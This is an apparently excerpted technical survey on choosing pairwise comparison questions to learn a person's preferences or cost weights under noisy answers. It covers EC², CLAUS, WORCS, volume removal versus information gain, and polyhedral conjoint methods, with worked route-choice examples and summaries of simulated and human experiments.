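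The bounds show how the two methods scale, but they don't show that reweighting needs fewer answers than repeated asking in a problem with eight candidates, or even 1,000. The bound for reweighting grows in proportion to log(N/δ), which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. The bound for repeated asking has an additional factor of about log log N, because more questions mean more majority votes that must all be right. Nowak conjectures that no method based on repeating questions can avoid some extra factor of this kind.

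### When people repeat their mistakes

Both remedies assume that a person's second answer to the same question is independent of her first. That is reasonable if her finger slipped, but much less so if she overlooked a doorway on the map or remembers her first answer. Someone who is wrong about which of two cities is further away will presumably still be wrong when asked again.

*Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) calls errors persistent if they recur whenever the same question is repeated. Repetition effectively removes independent errors, but it doesn't help with persistent ones, because 46 repeats give the learner 46 copies of the same answer. In the route example, repeated asking then succeeds only if all three original answers are right, which has a probability of 51% however large R is. Reweighting can also fail, because it counts each repeat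 as new evidence and may assign the wrong candidate a probability close to 1.

If repeating a question always gets the same answer, the pool of pairs limits what any method can learn. The candidates 5/16 and 7/16 give different predictions only for the pair with its threshold at 6/16. If the two candidates are equally likely and the person's answer to that pair is wrong with probability 0.2, no method can choose correctly between them more than 80% of the time.

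A learner may do better by asking about *different* pairs that separate the same candidates. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) uses this idea for labelling points. Its algorithm takes a majority vote over other points in the same cell instead of asking for one point's label repeatedly, and it abandons the point if no clear majority emerges in time. In the route example, one pair could offer a route that is 3 minutes faster and 5 points riskier than the other, and a second pair could offer one that is 6 minutes faster and 10 points riskier. Both pairs have their threshold at 6/16, but they can be routes through different parts of the building, so the person may not make the same mistake twice. If she underestimates every delay, however, her answers will all be biased in the same direction, so voting won't help, and perhaps no candidate describes her answers.

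Algorithms can also plan for persistent errors directly. *Optimal Decision Tree and Adaptive Submodular Ranking with Noisy Outcomes* (2023) gives algorithms for choosing tests when repeating a test always returns the same result. Their guarantees are nearly the best possible and weaken gradually as more outcomes become uncertain.

### Grouping the possible mistakes

*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) handles persistent errors by replacing each candidate with several versions. Suppose the person will get exactly one comparison in the pool wrong, and each is equally likely to be that one. For a pool of 20 comparisons, the learner replaces each candidate with 20 *noisy versions*, each with a different answer reversed. Each version predicts a definite answer to every comparison, including the mistaken one, so the learner can go back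 to strict elimination. After asking about the whole pool, it can identify the candidate as long as any two candidates originally disagreed on at least three comparisons.

The learner needs to know only which candidate the remaining versions belong to, but generalised binary search also uses questions to find out which mistake the person made. Golovin and colleagues show that this can add many unnecessary questions. Suppose there are 100 equally likely versions, where the first 99 belong to one candidate and the last belongs to another. The pool has 100 comparisons, each of which separates a different version from the other 99. Asking the comparison for the last version identifies the candidate immediately. But all 100 comparisons split the versions equally unevenly, so generalised binary search doesn't favour that one. If it asks them in order, it needs about 50 questions on average.

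Measuring information gain about the candidates instead of the versions can also fail, because some questions are useful only in combination. Suppose half of all users have mixed up the two buttons, so each of the eight route candidates has a normal version and a reversed one. The answer to any single comparison then gives no information about t. In one of the pairs in the pool, one route is both faster and safer than the other, so asking about that pair would show whether the person has mixed up the buttons. Three more questions would then identify t. But the pair's information gain about t is zero, the same as that of a useless question.

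Golovin and colleagues construct a larger problem of this kind with comparisons that each test one candidate. The rule always selects these comparisons because they give a little information immediately. With 1,024 candidates, it uses at least 512 questions on average, although 11 are enough.

### The EC² rule

Their alternative is called EC², for "equivalence class edge cutting". It works as follows:

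1. Put all the noisy versions of a candidate into one group.
2. Draw an edge between every two versions that belong to different groups. The edge's weight is the product of their probabilities.
3. Ask the comparison that is expected to cut the most edge weight, divided by its cost if some questions take longer than others. An answer cuts an edge if it rules out the version at either end.
4. Stop when all the remaining versions belong to the same group.

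In the example with 100 versions, all 99 edges lead to the last version. The comparison for that version always cuts all 99, since the answer rules out either that version or all the others. Any other comparison cuts two edges on average, so EC² selects the right comparison first.

Under the rule, checking for mixed-up buttons also counts as useful. The 16 versions have 112 edges between different values of t. Asking about the faster, safer route leaves eight versions and 28 edges, so it cuts three-quarters of those edges, while a useless question cuts none.

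Some uncertainty would often remain even if the person answered every comparison in the pool. In that case, each group consists of the complete sets of answers that lead to the same final choice of candidate. EC² is designed to reach the conclusion that the learner would draw from the whole pool, which may still be wrong.

### What is proved about EC²

Golovin and colleagues state that the average cost of EC² is at most

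2 ln(1 / smallest probability) + 1

times that of the best plan, where the smallest probability is that of the rarest version. But they derive this from the general theorem on adaptive submodularity in which Nan and Saligrama later found a flaw.

A newer result can take its place. Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022), in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*, prove a ratio of 4(1 + ln(Q/η)) for problems in which the benefit so far depends only on the answers seen. Q is the total benefit the learner has to collect, and η is the smallest amount that can still be missing before it finishes. They don't discuss EC², but its edge weights appear to meet their conditions, with Q at most 1 and η at least the square of the smallest probability. The ratio would then be at most

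4 × (1 + 2 ln(1 / smallest probability))

For 1,000 equally likely versions, this is 59 instead of the original 15.

The original theorem is false as stated. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) gives an example with four items in which the theorem implies that always taking the best immediate option is optimal, but doing so costs at least 15% more than the best plan. A computer search found a case where it costs 30% more. The same example disproves the version with a squared logarithm that Golovin and Krause published as a correction, so the squared ratio for the even-split rule no longer has a valid proof. This makes no practical difference, because Dasgupta's separate bound for that rule is never larger.

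Even a valid ratio is of little use when there are many possible patterns of mistakes. With eight equally likely candidates and 20 comparisons, each answered wrongly with probability 0.2, every candidate has about a million possible patterns of right and wrong answers. The formula then gives a ratio of 278, although asking every question in the pool takes only 20 questions.

### An experiment on how people choose between gambles

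Keeping track of so many versions is also impractical, so Golovin and colleagues developed an approximation called EffECXtive. It works with the original candidates and asks the question expected to increase the sum of their squared probabilities the most. For the eight route candidates with an error rate of 0.2, this sum starts at 0.125. The four-against-four comparison raises it to 0.170, and a one-against-seven comparison to 0.150 on average.

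They tested it on a question from economics. The candidates were four theories of how people choose between gambles:

- *expected value*, which considers only the average payoff;
- *prospect theory*, in which losses count for more than gains and people misjudge probabilities;
- a theory that weighs the mean, spread and skewness of the payoffs;
- *constant relative risk aversion*, in which each additional dollar matters less.

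Each question was a comparison between two lotteries that could pay −10, 0 or 10 dollars with different probabilities.

The researchers first simulated 1,000 people whose answers followed the Bradley-Terry model. EffECXtive identified the right theory more often than information gain did, and information gain did better than random questions. Generalised binary search and uncertainty sampling both did significantly worse than random questions. Uncertainty sampling asks the question whose answer is hardest to predict, so it can end up asking about near-ties. In another 500 simulations, the theories' parameters were also uncertain. EffECXtive and information gain still beat random questions, but information gain was marginally ahead of EffECXtive.

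Eleven people then answered 30 questions each, which EffECXtive chose as they went. To give them a reason to answer carefully, the researchers picked one question at random and paid each person according to the lottery they had chosen. Expected value best described seven people, prospect theory two, and each of the other theories one. (The paper says "7 out of 10" for expected value, but its counts add up to 11.) Golovin and colleagues found the expected value result unsurprising, given their subjects' quantitative abilities.

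The experiment shows that EffECXtive is fast enough to use while a person waits for the next question. It doesn't show that EffECXtive needs fewer answers from real people, because nobody answered questions chosen by another rule. There is also no independent way to check which theory was right for each person. The evidence that EffECXtive beats other rules comes from simulated people, who made mistakes in exactly the way the model assumes.

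## Should the person be allowed to answer "about equal"?

If the nurse sees two routes that cost her 14.0 and 14.1, a forced choice is close to a coin toss. Holladay and colleagues argue that such noisy answers increase the number of questions a learner needs. They also point out that people can usually tell when a comparison is difficult, and that this is useful information. If the nurse can't choose, the two routes probably cost her about the same:

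| cost of left − cost of right | < ε

Here ε is her *threshold*, the smallest difference in cost that makes her choose one option. With a linear cost, an answer of "about equal" restricts the weights to a band around the plane where both options cost the same, and a definite answer restricts them to one side of that plane.

Allowing "about equal" makes the length of the feature difference matter. Pairs with feature differences of (−4, 2) and (−8, 4) were interchangeable under forced, error-free choice. But the cost difference is always twice as large for the second pair, so its "about equal" band is half as wide. A learner that receives "about equal" for the first pair can therefore still learn something from the second.

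### How CLAUS works

The learner doesn't know the nurse's threshold, and it has no use for the threshold except to interpret her answers. Holladay and colleagues' algorithm, CLAUS (Comparison Learning Algorithm for Uncertain Situations), therefore considers several thresholds without trying to find out which one is right. It adapts EC², the rule that groups the noisy versions of each candidate:

1. Pair every candidate cost function with every possible threshold. Four cost functions and three thresholds give 12 versions.
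2. Group the versions by cost function and draw edges between the groups, as in EC². The 12 versions have 54 edges.
3. Ask the comparison that is expected to remove the most edge weight.
4. Multiply each version's weight by the probability of the person's answer under that version, and update the edge weights.
5. Return to step 3.

No edge connects two versions that differ only in their threshold. Once a single cost function remains, a question that would reveal the threshold removes no edge weight, so CLAUS gains nothing by asking it.

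Holladay and colleagues give the probabilities of the three answers up to a common factor, which makes them add up to one. If d is the cost of the left option minus the cost of the right one, the probabilities are proportional to

- e^(−γd) for "left";
- e^(γd) for "right";
- e^(−d²/ε²) for "about equal".

The number γ describes how consistently the person answers. With γ = 1 and ε = 1, the formulas give these probabilities:

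| Difference in cost | Lower-cost option | "About equal" | Higher-cost option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 26% | 20% |
| 2 | 98% | 0.2% | 2% |

Under these formulas, the probability of "about equal" never exceeds one in three, even for identical options and whatever the threshold. The model therefore underestimates how often people will answer "about equal" if they do so whenever two options seem alike. The answer is still very informative, because it multiplies the odds of a cost function that predicts an exact tie, relative to one that predicts a difference of 2, by 137.

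For example, pairing each of the eight route candidates from t = 1/16 to 15/16 with a threshold of 0.5 or 1.5 gives 16 versions with 112 edges. To keep the example simple, the person says "about equal" exactly when the cost difference is below her threshold. If one route is 1 minute faster and 1 point safer than another, it costs 1 less for every value of t, so the answer reveals only the threshold and leaves 28 edges. If one route is instead 2 minutes faster but 2 points riskier, the answer also depends on t and leaves 15.5 edges on average, so CLAUS would ask about that pair.

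The example also shows a weakness of thresholds. A threshold of 1.5 implies that the person will call the first pair "about equal", although one route is better in both respects. Most people would presumably notice this and choose the better route.

### A test with lines

To test CLAUS on people, Holladay and colleagues used a task with a known cost function, so that they could check what the algorithm learned. The participants saw two lines and judged which was longer. The researchers compared forced choice with a version that allowed an undecided answer, and they considered two labels for that answer, "about equal" and "I am not sure". They made three predictions:

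- the label would affect how well people performed;
- allowing for uncertainty would reduce the number of questions;
- the result would be as accurate as with forced choice.

According to the abstract, the study "suggests" that CLAUS uses fewer questions than algorithms that force a choice, with nearly the same accuracy. This supports the second prediction and comes close to the third, but the abstract gives no figures and doesn't indicate how many fewer questions CLAUS used or whether the label mattered.

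Line lengths are also an easier test than preferences, because a person who can't tell which of two lines is longer simply can't see the difference. But a nurse comparing two routes may see that one takes a minute longer and still not know whether she minds.

### When a third answer is worth more

An answer chosen from three equally likely options carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, compared with 1 bit for two options. But if the person nearly always says "about equal", the learner can predict her answer and learns little from it.

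In one pair, one route is 2 minutes faster and 2 points riskier than the other. The cost difference is 4t − 2, which ranges from −1.75 for t = 1/16 to 1.75 for t = 15/16. The table shows how many of the eight candidates predict each answer and how many bits the answer provides if the learner knows ε. The last two columns are for forced choice. In one, the person always picks the option she prefers, however slightly. In the other, she guesses whenever the difference is below her threshold.

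| ε | Faster, about equal, safer | Three answers | Forced, never wrong | Forced, guessing on near-ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3, 2, 3 | 1.56 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2, 4, 2 | 1.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1, 6, 1 | 1.06 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0, 8, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The general formula is short. Let u be the probability of an undecided answer, and suppose the other two answers are equally likely. The three answers then provide

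h(u) + (1 − u)

bits, where h(u) = −u log₂ u − (1 − u) log₂ (1 − u). Forced choice with guessing provides only 1 − u bits, so the third answer adds h(u) bits, which is never negative. If the person would have answered every near-tie correctly, forced choice provides 1 bit, and the third answer makes things worse once u is above about 0.77.

Whether to offer "about equal" as an answer depends mainly on what people do when they have to choose. If they would guess, offering it loses no information. If they have a slight preference but answer "about equal" to avoid thinking about it, the learner may lose information that a forced choice would have revealed.

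With ε = 0.5, a learner that can construct pairs can identify t with two questions instead of three. Suppose the person prefers the faster route in the first comparison, which leaves 1/16, 3/16 and 5/16 as candidates for t. The learner then offers a route that is 3 minutes faster and 13 points riskier. The cost difference is −2, 0 or 2 for the three candidates, so each predicts a different answer. The other cases work the same way. However, the learner must know the threshold to plan this way, and some of the reduction in questions is lost if it doesn't.

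### People who answer only when they are sure

In *Comparison Based Learning from Weak Oracles*, Kazemi, Chen and colleagues (2018) study a person who has a target in mind, such as her favourite film, and is asked which of two options is closer to it, as in the picture search by Karbasi and colleagues. She may decline to answer but never answers wrongly. Kazemi and colleagues reject asking the same question repeatedly because it uses too many questions and because some comparisons are hard even for experts.

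The person is certain to answer only if one option is at least α times as far from the target as the other. Otherwise she may decline or give the correct answer. With α = 2, she must answer if the two distances are 3 and 7, but she may decline if they are 3 and 5. If she declines, the learner can infer that the distances are within a factor of α of each other, but if she answers, it can infer only which option is closer, since she may have answered a near-tie.

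This threshold is a ratio, whereas the one in CLAUS is a fixed difference. With a ratio, a gap of 2 is decisive between distances of 1 and 3 but not between 101 and 103. That seems right for similarity, because people have difficulty ranking two films that are both nothing like their favourite.

The natural extension of generalised binary search chooses the comparison that makes the largest of the three groups of candidates as small as possible. Like generalised binary search, it is too slow for large databases. Kazemi and colleagues propose a simpler method, WORCS-II, which picks two remaining objects that are far apart. If the person chooses one, the method removes every object that is at least α times closer to the other. If the person declines to choose, it removes the objects that are clearly closer to one of the two than to the other.

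They tested several rules with simulated users on four datasets. When the two distances were within a factor of α, the user answered with a probability that rose with their ratio. For example, with α = 2, the user answered 74% of the time when the distances were 3 and 5. The table gives the average number of questions before the learner found the target.

| Rule for choosing a pair | Films | Wine | Music | Iris flowers |
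|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far apart (WORCS-II, weak version) | 10.8 | 6.1 | 12.7 | 7.0 |
| Random, from the remaining objects | 11.5 | 7.0 | 14.3 | 7.9 |
| Most even three-way split | 9.0 | 22.8 | 36.9 | 9.8 |
| Closest together | 49.5 | 35.2 | 143.6 | 19.9 |

Asking about the closest pair is by far the worst of these rules, as expected from the argument about near-ties. The three-way split did worse than random pairs on three of the four datasets. One likely reason is that the rule assigns each object to a single answer, while an object in the near-tie zone can remain a candidate after either a definite answer or an undecided one. On the film dataset, however, the three-way split needed the fewest questions, although Kazemi and colleagues write that the weak version of WORCS-II outperformed all the other algorithms.

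WORCS-II has a modest advantage over random pairs, which needed 6–15% more questions. Its theoretical guarantee adds little. The bound is proportional to the entropy of the prior, but it also depends on how much the number of objects in a neighbourhood can grow when its radius doubles, in any subset of the database. In a database of 1,000 objects spaced one unit apart along a line, one such subset is the first object and the last 500. Doubling the radius around the first object from 499.5 to 999 raises the count from 1 to 501. With α = 2, the bound then exceeds a million questions.

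Kazemi and colleagues also have a method, WORCS-I, whose guarantee requires only that neighbourhoods grow slowly in the full database. It covers the remaining objects with small balls and compares their centres until one centre beats all the distant ones. WORCS-I took 595 questions on the films and 648 on the music, so despite its weaker assumption it is of little practical use at this scale.

### Choosing questions that are easy to answer

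A learner can try to avoid near-ties instead of offering a third answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. If speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second are equally likely to be right, asking the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 splits the possibilities evenly. The answer would be very informative if the person could tell the two speeds apart.

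Bıyık and colleagues found a more serious flaw in *volume removal*, a common rule that picks the question whose answer is expected to remove the most probability. Comparing two identical movements is useless, but it gets the highest possible score because both answers are equally likely. They say the rule has worked in practice because the search for the highest-scoring question usually stops at a good question before finding this one.

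Information gain fixes this because it is low when the person herself would be unsure of the answer. Volume removal gives the same score to a pair of identical routes and to a pair for which half the candidates firmly predict one answer and half the other. Information gain gives the first pair 0 bits and the second nearly 1, so it favors easy questions without an extra term.

Bıyık and colleagues also let simulated users say "about equal". In terms of costs, their model is

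P(first) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ + cost of first − cost of second))

P(about equal) = (e^(2δ) − 1) × P(first) × P(second)

P(second) has the same form as P(first) with the two costs swapped. The parameter δ is the smallest difference the person can perceive, and δ = 0 gives the Bradley-Terry model. With δ = 1, the person answers "about equal" 46% of the time when the two costs are exactly equal. A larger δ can bring this arbitrarily close to 100%, which is not possible with the CLAUS formulas.

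In this model, allowing "about equal" helps even when that answer itself gives no information. Suppose two candidate cost functions are equally likely. Under one, the first option costs 2 more than the second, and under the other it costs 2 less. Both give "about equal" the same probability, 22%, so hearing it doesn't change the learner's beliefs. But the proportion of wrong answers among the definite ones falls to 6%, from 12% under forced choice. Overall, the question provides 0.52 bits instead of 0.47.

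In the simulations, 100 users with random weights answered questions about four tasks, including driving and a robot arm reaching past obstacles. The learner was faster when it chose questions by information gain than by volume removal, whether or not users could answer "about equal". Allowing that answer also reduced the number of wrong answers. To test whether "about equal" answers are themselves informative, Bıyık and colleagues also ran the learner with these answers discarded. It learned more slowly in three of the tasks and about as fast in the fourth.

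The learner doesn't need to know δ. In another simulation, each user's δ was a random number between 0 and 2. Knowing it helped, but a learner that had to infer it still did better with three answers than with two. Choosing a question takes more computation when δ and the weights are both uncertain. Bıyık and colleagues suggest a faster approximation that learns δ and the weights together, but it may use some questions to learn about δ, which CLAUS avoids.

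They then tested the two rules on people, 15 in simulated driving and throwing tasks and 12 with a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions, half chosen by each rule, in random order. Participants rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three tasks, and in the two simulated tasks they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. But participants had to choose one of the two options, so these results support asking easier questions but don't test adding "about equal". The evidence for adding it comes from simulated users who behave as the model assumes.

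### Pairs that are too different

The Bradley-Terry model implies that mistakes become rarer as the cost difference between two options grows, so a learner designed to ask easy questions will tend to show very different options. But Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* that people also answer unreliably when the options are very dissimilar, because they have no common basis for comparing them.

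They use the ideal-point model, in which the person prefers the option closer to her ideal. If A is the squared distance from her ideal point to the second option and B the squared distance to the first, the probability that she chooses the first is

1 / (1 + e^(−f)), where f = (A − B) / (σ₀ × √(A² + B²))

and σ₀ sets the amount of noise. Suppose her ideal point is at position 1 on a line and the two options are equally far from 0, on opposite sides. With σ₀ = 0.3, she picks the closer option

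- 71% of the time if the options are at −0.1 and 0.1;
- 97% of the time if they are at −1 and 1;
- 71% of the time if they are at −10 and 10.

In the last case the options are 9 and 11 units from her ideal, so neither is much good and the ratio of the distances is close to one. Only this ratio matters, as in the model by Kazemi and colleagues, so dividing every distance by ten leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The model therefore implies that a person can distinguish two options however close together they are, as long as her ideal point is proportionally close to them. A fixed threshold such as ε implies that she will say "about equal" once the distances are small enough.

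Nadagouda and colleagues' method, Info-Synth, constructs good pairs without scoring a whole pool. It represents the learner's beliefs about the ideal point as a bell-shaped distribution. It puts the midpoint between the two options at the distribution's mean, so that both answers are equally likely, and separates the options along the direction in which the ideal point is most uncertain.

A one-dimensional search then sets how far apart the two options should be. Each option's distance from the mean is roughly the square root of the total variance. If the standard deviations are 3 and 4 in two independent directions, the total variance is 25, so the options start about 5 units on either side of the mean. They move closer together as uncertainty falls.

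If the learner must use a fixed pool, replacing each constructed option with its nearest neighbour can ruin the pair, because the new pair may have quite a different midpoint or direction. Nadagouda and colleagues look for existing pairs that resemble the constructed one, then calculate the information gain only for the best matches. They tested this on an existing dataset of users' comparisons of text summaries, including 1,874 comparisons from one user. The method predicted that user's preferences about as accurately as a learner that scored every pair, and it chose each question much faster.

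They also tuned three settings of a simulated wheeled robot. An automated judge answered the questions, making more mistakes when the two tracking errors were similar. Info-Synth had the lowest tracking error in every experiment, though scoring a pool came close in some. On artificial data, Info-Synth clearly beat an earlier way of constructing questions when σ₀ was 0.1, but only barely when σ₀ was 0.001. However, the earlier method wasn't designed for this kind of noise. None of the experiments tested whether people become less reliable when options are very different.

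If the person can answer "about equal", undecided answers become harder to interpret. A nurse comparing a long route through empty corridors with a short one through a crowded waiting room might hesitate because the two seem equally good to her, or because she doesn't know how to weigh them. CLAUS treats both as evidence that the costs are close, and in the second case it would favour the wrong cost functions. The button's label may therefore matter, since "about equal" describes only the first case, while "I am not sure" fits both.

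## How are comparisons chosen when the weights can take any value?

The route example allowed only eight values of t, but a real person's t could be any number between 0 and 1. With more features, her weights could be any point in a space of several dimensions. A fixed pool of comparisons divides this space into a finite number of regions, each of which can be treated as one candidate, but there can be far too many to check. With five features, 190 comparisons can produce as many as 105 million regions. A learner that constructs its own comparisons has no fixed list of candidates.

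Such a learner can measure the volume of the weights that are still possible. Bıyık and Sadigh limit the length of the weight vector, so with three features the possible weights initially fill a ball. Each error-free answer rules out the weights on one side of a plane through the ball's centre. If all directions are equally likely at the start, the probability of each answer is the share of the remaining volume on its side of the plane. The comparison with the most even split is therefore the one whose plane cuts the remaining volume in half.

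With two features, area replaces volume. The nurse's first two answers left a wedge between lines of slope 2 and 4, which are at 63.4° and 76.0° to the horizontal axis. The line halfway between them, at 69.7°, has a slope of 2.7. The next question should therefore be whether she would accept one more close pass to save 2.7 minutes.

### Estimating volumes from samples

Calculating exact volumes becomes impractical as the number of features grows, so learners estimate them. Suppose the learner draws 1,000 independent random weight vectors from the remaining region, and the person would choose the first option under 480 of them. The learner then estimates that 48% of the volume is on that side of the plane, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, however many features there are.

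Drawing the samples is harder. Sadigh and colleagues use a *Metropolis algorithm*, a random walk through the space of weights. Each step proposes a small random change to the current weight vector and compares the new vector's posterior probability with the old one's. If the new vector is more probable, the walk moves there. If it is 30% as probable, the walk moves there 30% of the time and otherwise stays put. In the long run, the walk visits each part of the space in proportion to its posterior probability. Each step needs only the ratio of two probabilities, so the learner never has to calculate the total volume.

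The same walk works when people make mistakes, so that each answer changes the probabilities of the weight vectors instead of ruling any out. To speed up the walk, Sadigh and colleagues replace the Bradley-Terry formula with a simpler one, which multiplies a vector's probability by 1 if its weights agree with the answer and by e^(−x) if they give the chosen option a cost that is higher by x. With either formula, the posterior has a single peak, so the walk can't get stuck on a smaller one.

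### When are the weights close enough?

With continuous weights, the learner can never narrow the candidates to one, so the designer must set a tolerance. One option is to limit the angle between the learned weight vector and the true one. Researchers usually report the cosine of this angle and call it *alignment*. It is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, about 0.985 if they are 10° apart and 0 if they are at right angles.

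The counting argument for lists also gives a lower bound on the number of questions when the weights can take any value. After q error-free answers, the learner can have reached at most 2^q different conclusions, and each is accurate enough only if the true direction lies in a small patch around it. With three features, a patch of radius 10° covers 1/132 of all directions, so the learner needs at least 132 possible conclusions and therefore at least eight questions.

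| Features | Fewest questions for 10° | Fewest questions for 1° |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 14 |
| 4 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 13 | 26 |
| 10 | 26 | 56 |

A tolerance ten times as strict adds about 3.3 questions for each feature after the first.

The angle between the true and estimated weights also depends on the units of the features. If the nurse's true weights are 1 per minute and 3 per close pass, and the learner's estimate is 1 and 2.5, the two vectors are 3.4° apart. If the designer measures delay in seconds, the same two sets of weights are only 0.06° apart.

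The designer can instead set a tolerance on predicted choices. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) report how well the learned function predicts choices, alongside alignment, in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*. They test the function on comparisons it wasn't fitted to and take the logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual answer. A function that always predicts 50% scores −0.69 per comparison, and one that is confident and right scores close to 0.

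The two tolerances are related. If feature differences are equally likely to point in any direction, two weight vectors 10° apart predict different answers to 10/180 of comparisons, or about 6%. Real options are rarely spread that evenly, so the same angle could produce many wrong predictions in one building and none in another. Neither tolerance measures whether the remaining error would change the robot's final choice of route.

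### A precedent from market research

Market researchers had a method for dividing a continuous region of weights well before the robot studies. In *choice-based conjoint analysis*, people pick which of several versions of a product they would buy, and researchers work out how much each feature contributes to the product's appeal. One questionnaire offered Polaroid cameras that differed in price, picture quality and other features.

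Most of these questionnaires gave everyone the same questions or used answers from earlier respondents to improve them. Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2004), in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, adapted each question to the same person's previous answers. They call the remaining region a polyhedron, a solid with flat sides, and look for questions that meet four criteria:

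- neither product is better in every respect;
- the dividing plane passes through the remaining region;
- all answers are about equally likely;
- the pieces are compact rather than long and thin.

The last criterion, which generalised binary search lacks, matters because volume alone doesn't determine accuracy. Suppose the remaining region is a rectangle 8 units long and 1 unit wide. Halving its length three times leaves a piece 1 unit by 1. Halving its width three times leaves a piece of the same area that is still 8 units long, so the learner has made no progress on the combination of weights it knew least about.

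To meet all four criteria, the plane should pass through the middle of the region at right angles to its longest axis. Finding that axis exactly would mean comparing all the corners, and in high dimensions there are too many. Toubia and colleagues instead find the *analytic centre*, the point with the largest product of distances to the sides, and fit an ellipsoid around it, because the longest axis of an ellipsoid is easy to calculate.

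The method starts with the region of weights that fit the answers so far and follows its longest axis in both directions to the edge. This gives two very different weight vectors. For each one, the method constructs the product that a person with those weights would like best within a budget. It sets the budget so that a person with the weights at the region's centre would like both products about equally, which makes the plane dividing the region pass close to the centre. To offer four products at once, it uses the two longest axes.

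Toubia and colleagues distinguish between two products that are equally *likely* to be chosen and two that are equally *liked*. The learner can't predict the answer because the person's weights could be on either side of the plane. The person likes both products equally only if her weights are on the plane, which Toubia and colleagues say is rare. They expected their questions not to tire people, and saw no fatigue in an application in which 354 people answered questions about executive education courses.

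The method picks questions without allowing for mistaken answers, which are handled in the statistical analysis afterwards. In simulations it did particularly well when people differed a lot from one another and answered consistently. *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* notes that response errors can propagate through the original method, so it adds a probability of error and allows a prior that favours some weights over others.

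### Volume removal in a driving simulator

Sadigh and colleagues built the possibility of mistakes into the choice of question. Let P(first | w) be the probability that a person with weights w chooses the first option under the Bradley-Terry model, and let p be its average over the current distribution of weights. If the person chooses the first option, the learner multiplies each weight vector's probability by P(first | w), and the total falls from 1 to p. The answer has "removed" a volume of 1 − p. If she chooses the second option, it removes p. The score of a comparison is the smaller of the two:

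volume removed = min{ p, 1 − p }

The average volume removed, 2p(1 − p), ranks comparisons in the same order. If people never make mistakes, the rule is the same as generalised binary search. The learner repeats four steps:

1. Draw samples from the current distribution of weights.
2. Construct a traffic situation and two manoeuvres for which the estimated score is as high as possible.
3. Ask the person which manoeuvre she prefers.
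4. Update the distribution and return to step 1.

In the second step, the learner searches over continuous quantities, such as the steering and acceleration at each moment. Because the score is an average over samples, the learner can calculate how a small change in steering would affect the score, and adjust the manoeuvres step by step.

In the driving experiment, the cost function had five features: closeness to the edge of the road, position in the lane, speed, heading and closeness to another car. A simulated user with hidden weights answered the questions. Sadigh and colleagues compared their learner with two simpler versions. One drew two weight vectors from the current distribution and showed the best manoeuvre for each, without optimising the question. The other chose the highest-scoring pair from a ready-made set.

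The full method had better alignment than both other versions. Judging from the test statistics, its average advantage across 2,000 paired measurements was 2.7 standard deviations over the first version and 0.8 over the second. Choosing questions therefore gave a more consistent advantage than constructing them. When the researchers let the learner pick feature differences directly, without having to find manoeuvres that produce them, constructing questions no longer helped.

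Sadigh and colleagues also asked real people ten questions each, starting from a distribution that already favoured reasonable driving. People preferred manoeuvres based on their learned weights to manoeuvres based on altered weights. But most of them ended up with very similar weights, so the study doesn't show that ten questions can capture individual taste. The researchers attribute this similarity to the limitations of their features and simulator.

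### Why two identical options get the top score

Volume removal is flawed because its score depends only on p, the probability of choosing the first option averaged over the weight vectors. If the two options are identical, every weight vector gives a probability of 1/2, so p is 1/2. But p is also 1/2 when half the weight vectors give a probability near 1 and the other half give one near 0, so both comparisons get the same score.

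Sadigh and colleagues prove a guarantee with the same weakness. Their rule removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best strategy if it asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For example, it removes at least 90% as much if it asks 2.3 times as many. But a learner that showed only pairs of identical options would remove half of the remaining volume with every answer, so it would satisfy the guarantee without learning anything.

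This flaw comes from the exact Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probabilities of the two answers add up to one. The simpler formula that Sadigh and colleagues use for sampling multiplies every weight vector's probability by 1 when the options are identical, so a score based on it would be zero.

Information gain avoids the flaw without changing the model. If h is the entropy of a two-way answer, as before, the formula for continuous weights is

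information gain = h(p) − average over w of h(P(first | w))

The second term, which has no equivalent in volume removal, measures how unsure the person herself would be. It is 1 bit for identical options, which cancels the first term, and zero for a perfect split.

Most comparisons are somewhere in between. Suppose two weight vectors are equally likely, and one gives the first option a higher cost than the second by some amount, while the other gives it a lower cost by the same amount.

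| Difference in cost | Volume removed | Information gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.87 |

Volume removal gives these comparisons the same score, although a difference of 2 provides about eleven times as much information as a difference of 0.5. Information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal, because both use the probability of each answer under each sample.

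### What the experiments found

In the simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, the learner picked each question from 500,000 ready-made pairs. It learned faster when it chose questions by information gain than by volume removal, and it received fewer wrong answers, especially to the early questions.

However, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did. Volume removal made the questions harder than random ones, and information gain removed most of that added difficulty. Random questions are probably easier to answer because two manoeuvres picked at random are usually quite different.

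In the study with real people, participants also said after each question whether they could tell the two options apart. Volume removal produced several pairs that they couldn't distinguish, while information gain avoided this problem. The difference was statistically significant in the driving and throwing simulations.

The theoretical case for information gain is less secure. Bıyık and colleagues state a guarantee like the one for volume removal, that the rule gathers nearly as much information as the best sequence if it asks somewhat more questions, but their proof doesn't cover the adaptive learner they tested. It relies on a theorem about sets of questions fixed in advance, where each question's expected value can only fall as the set grows. When the learner reacts to answers, a question can become more informative, as the threshold at 4/16 did in the route example.

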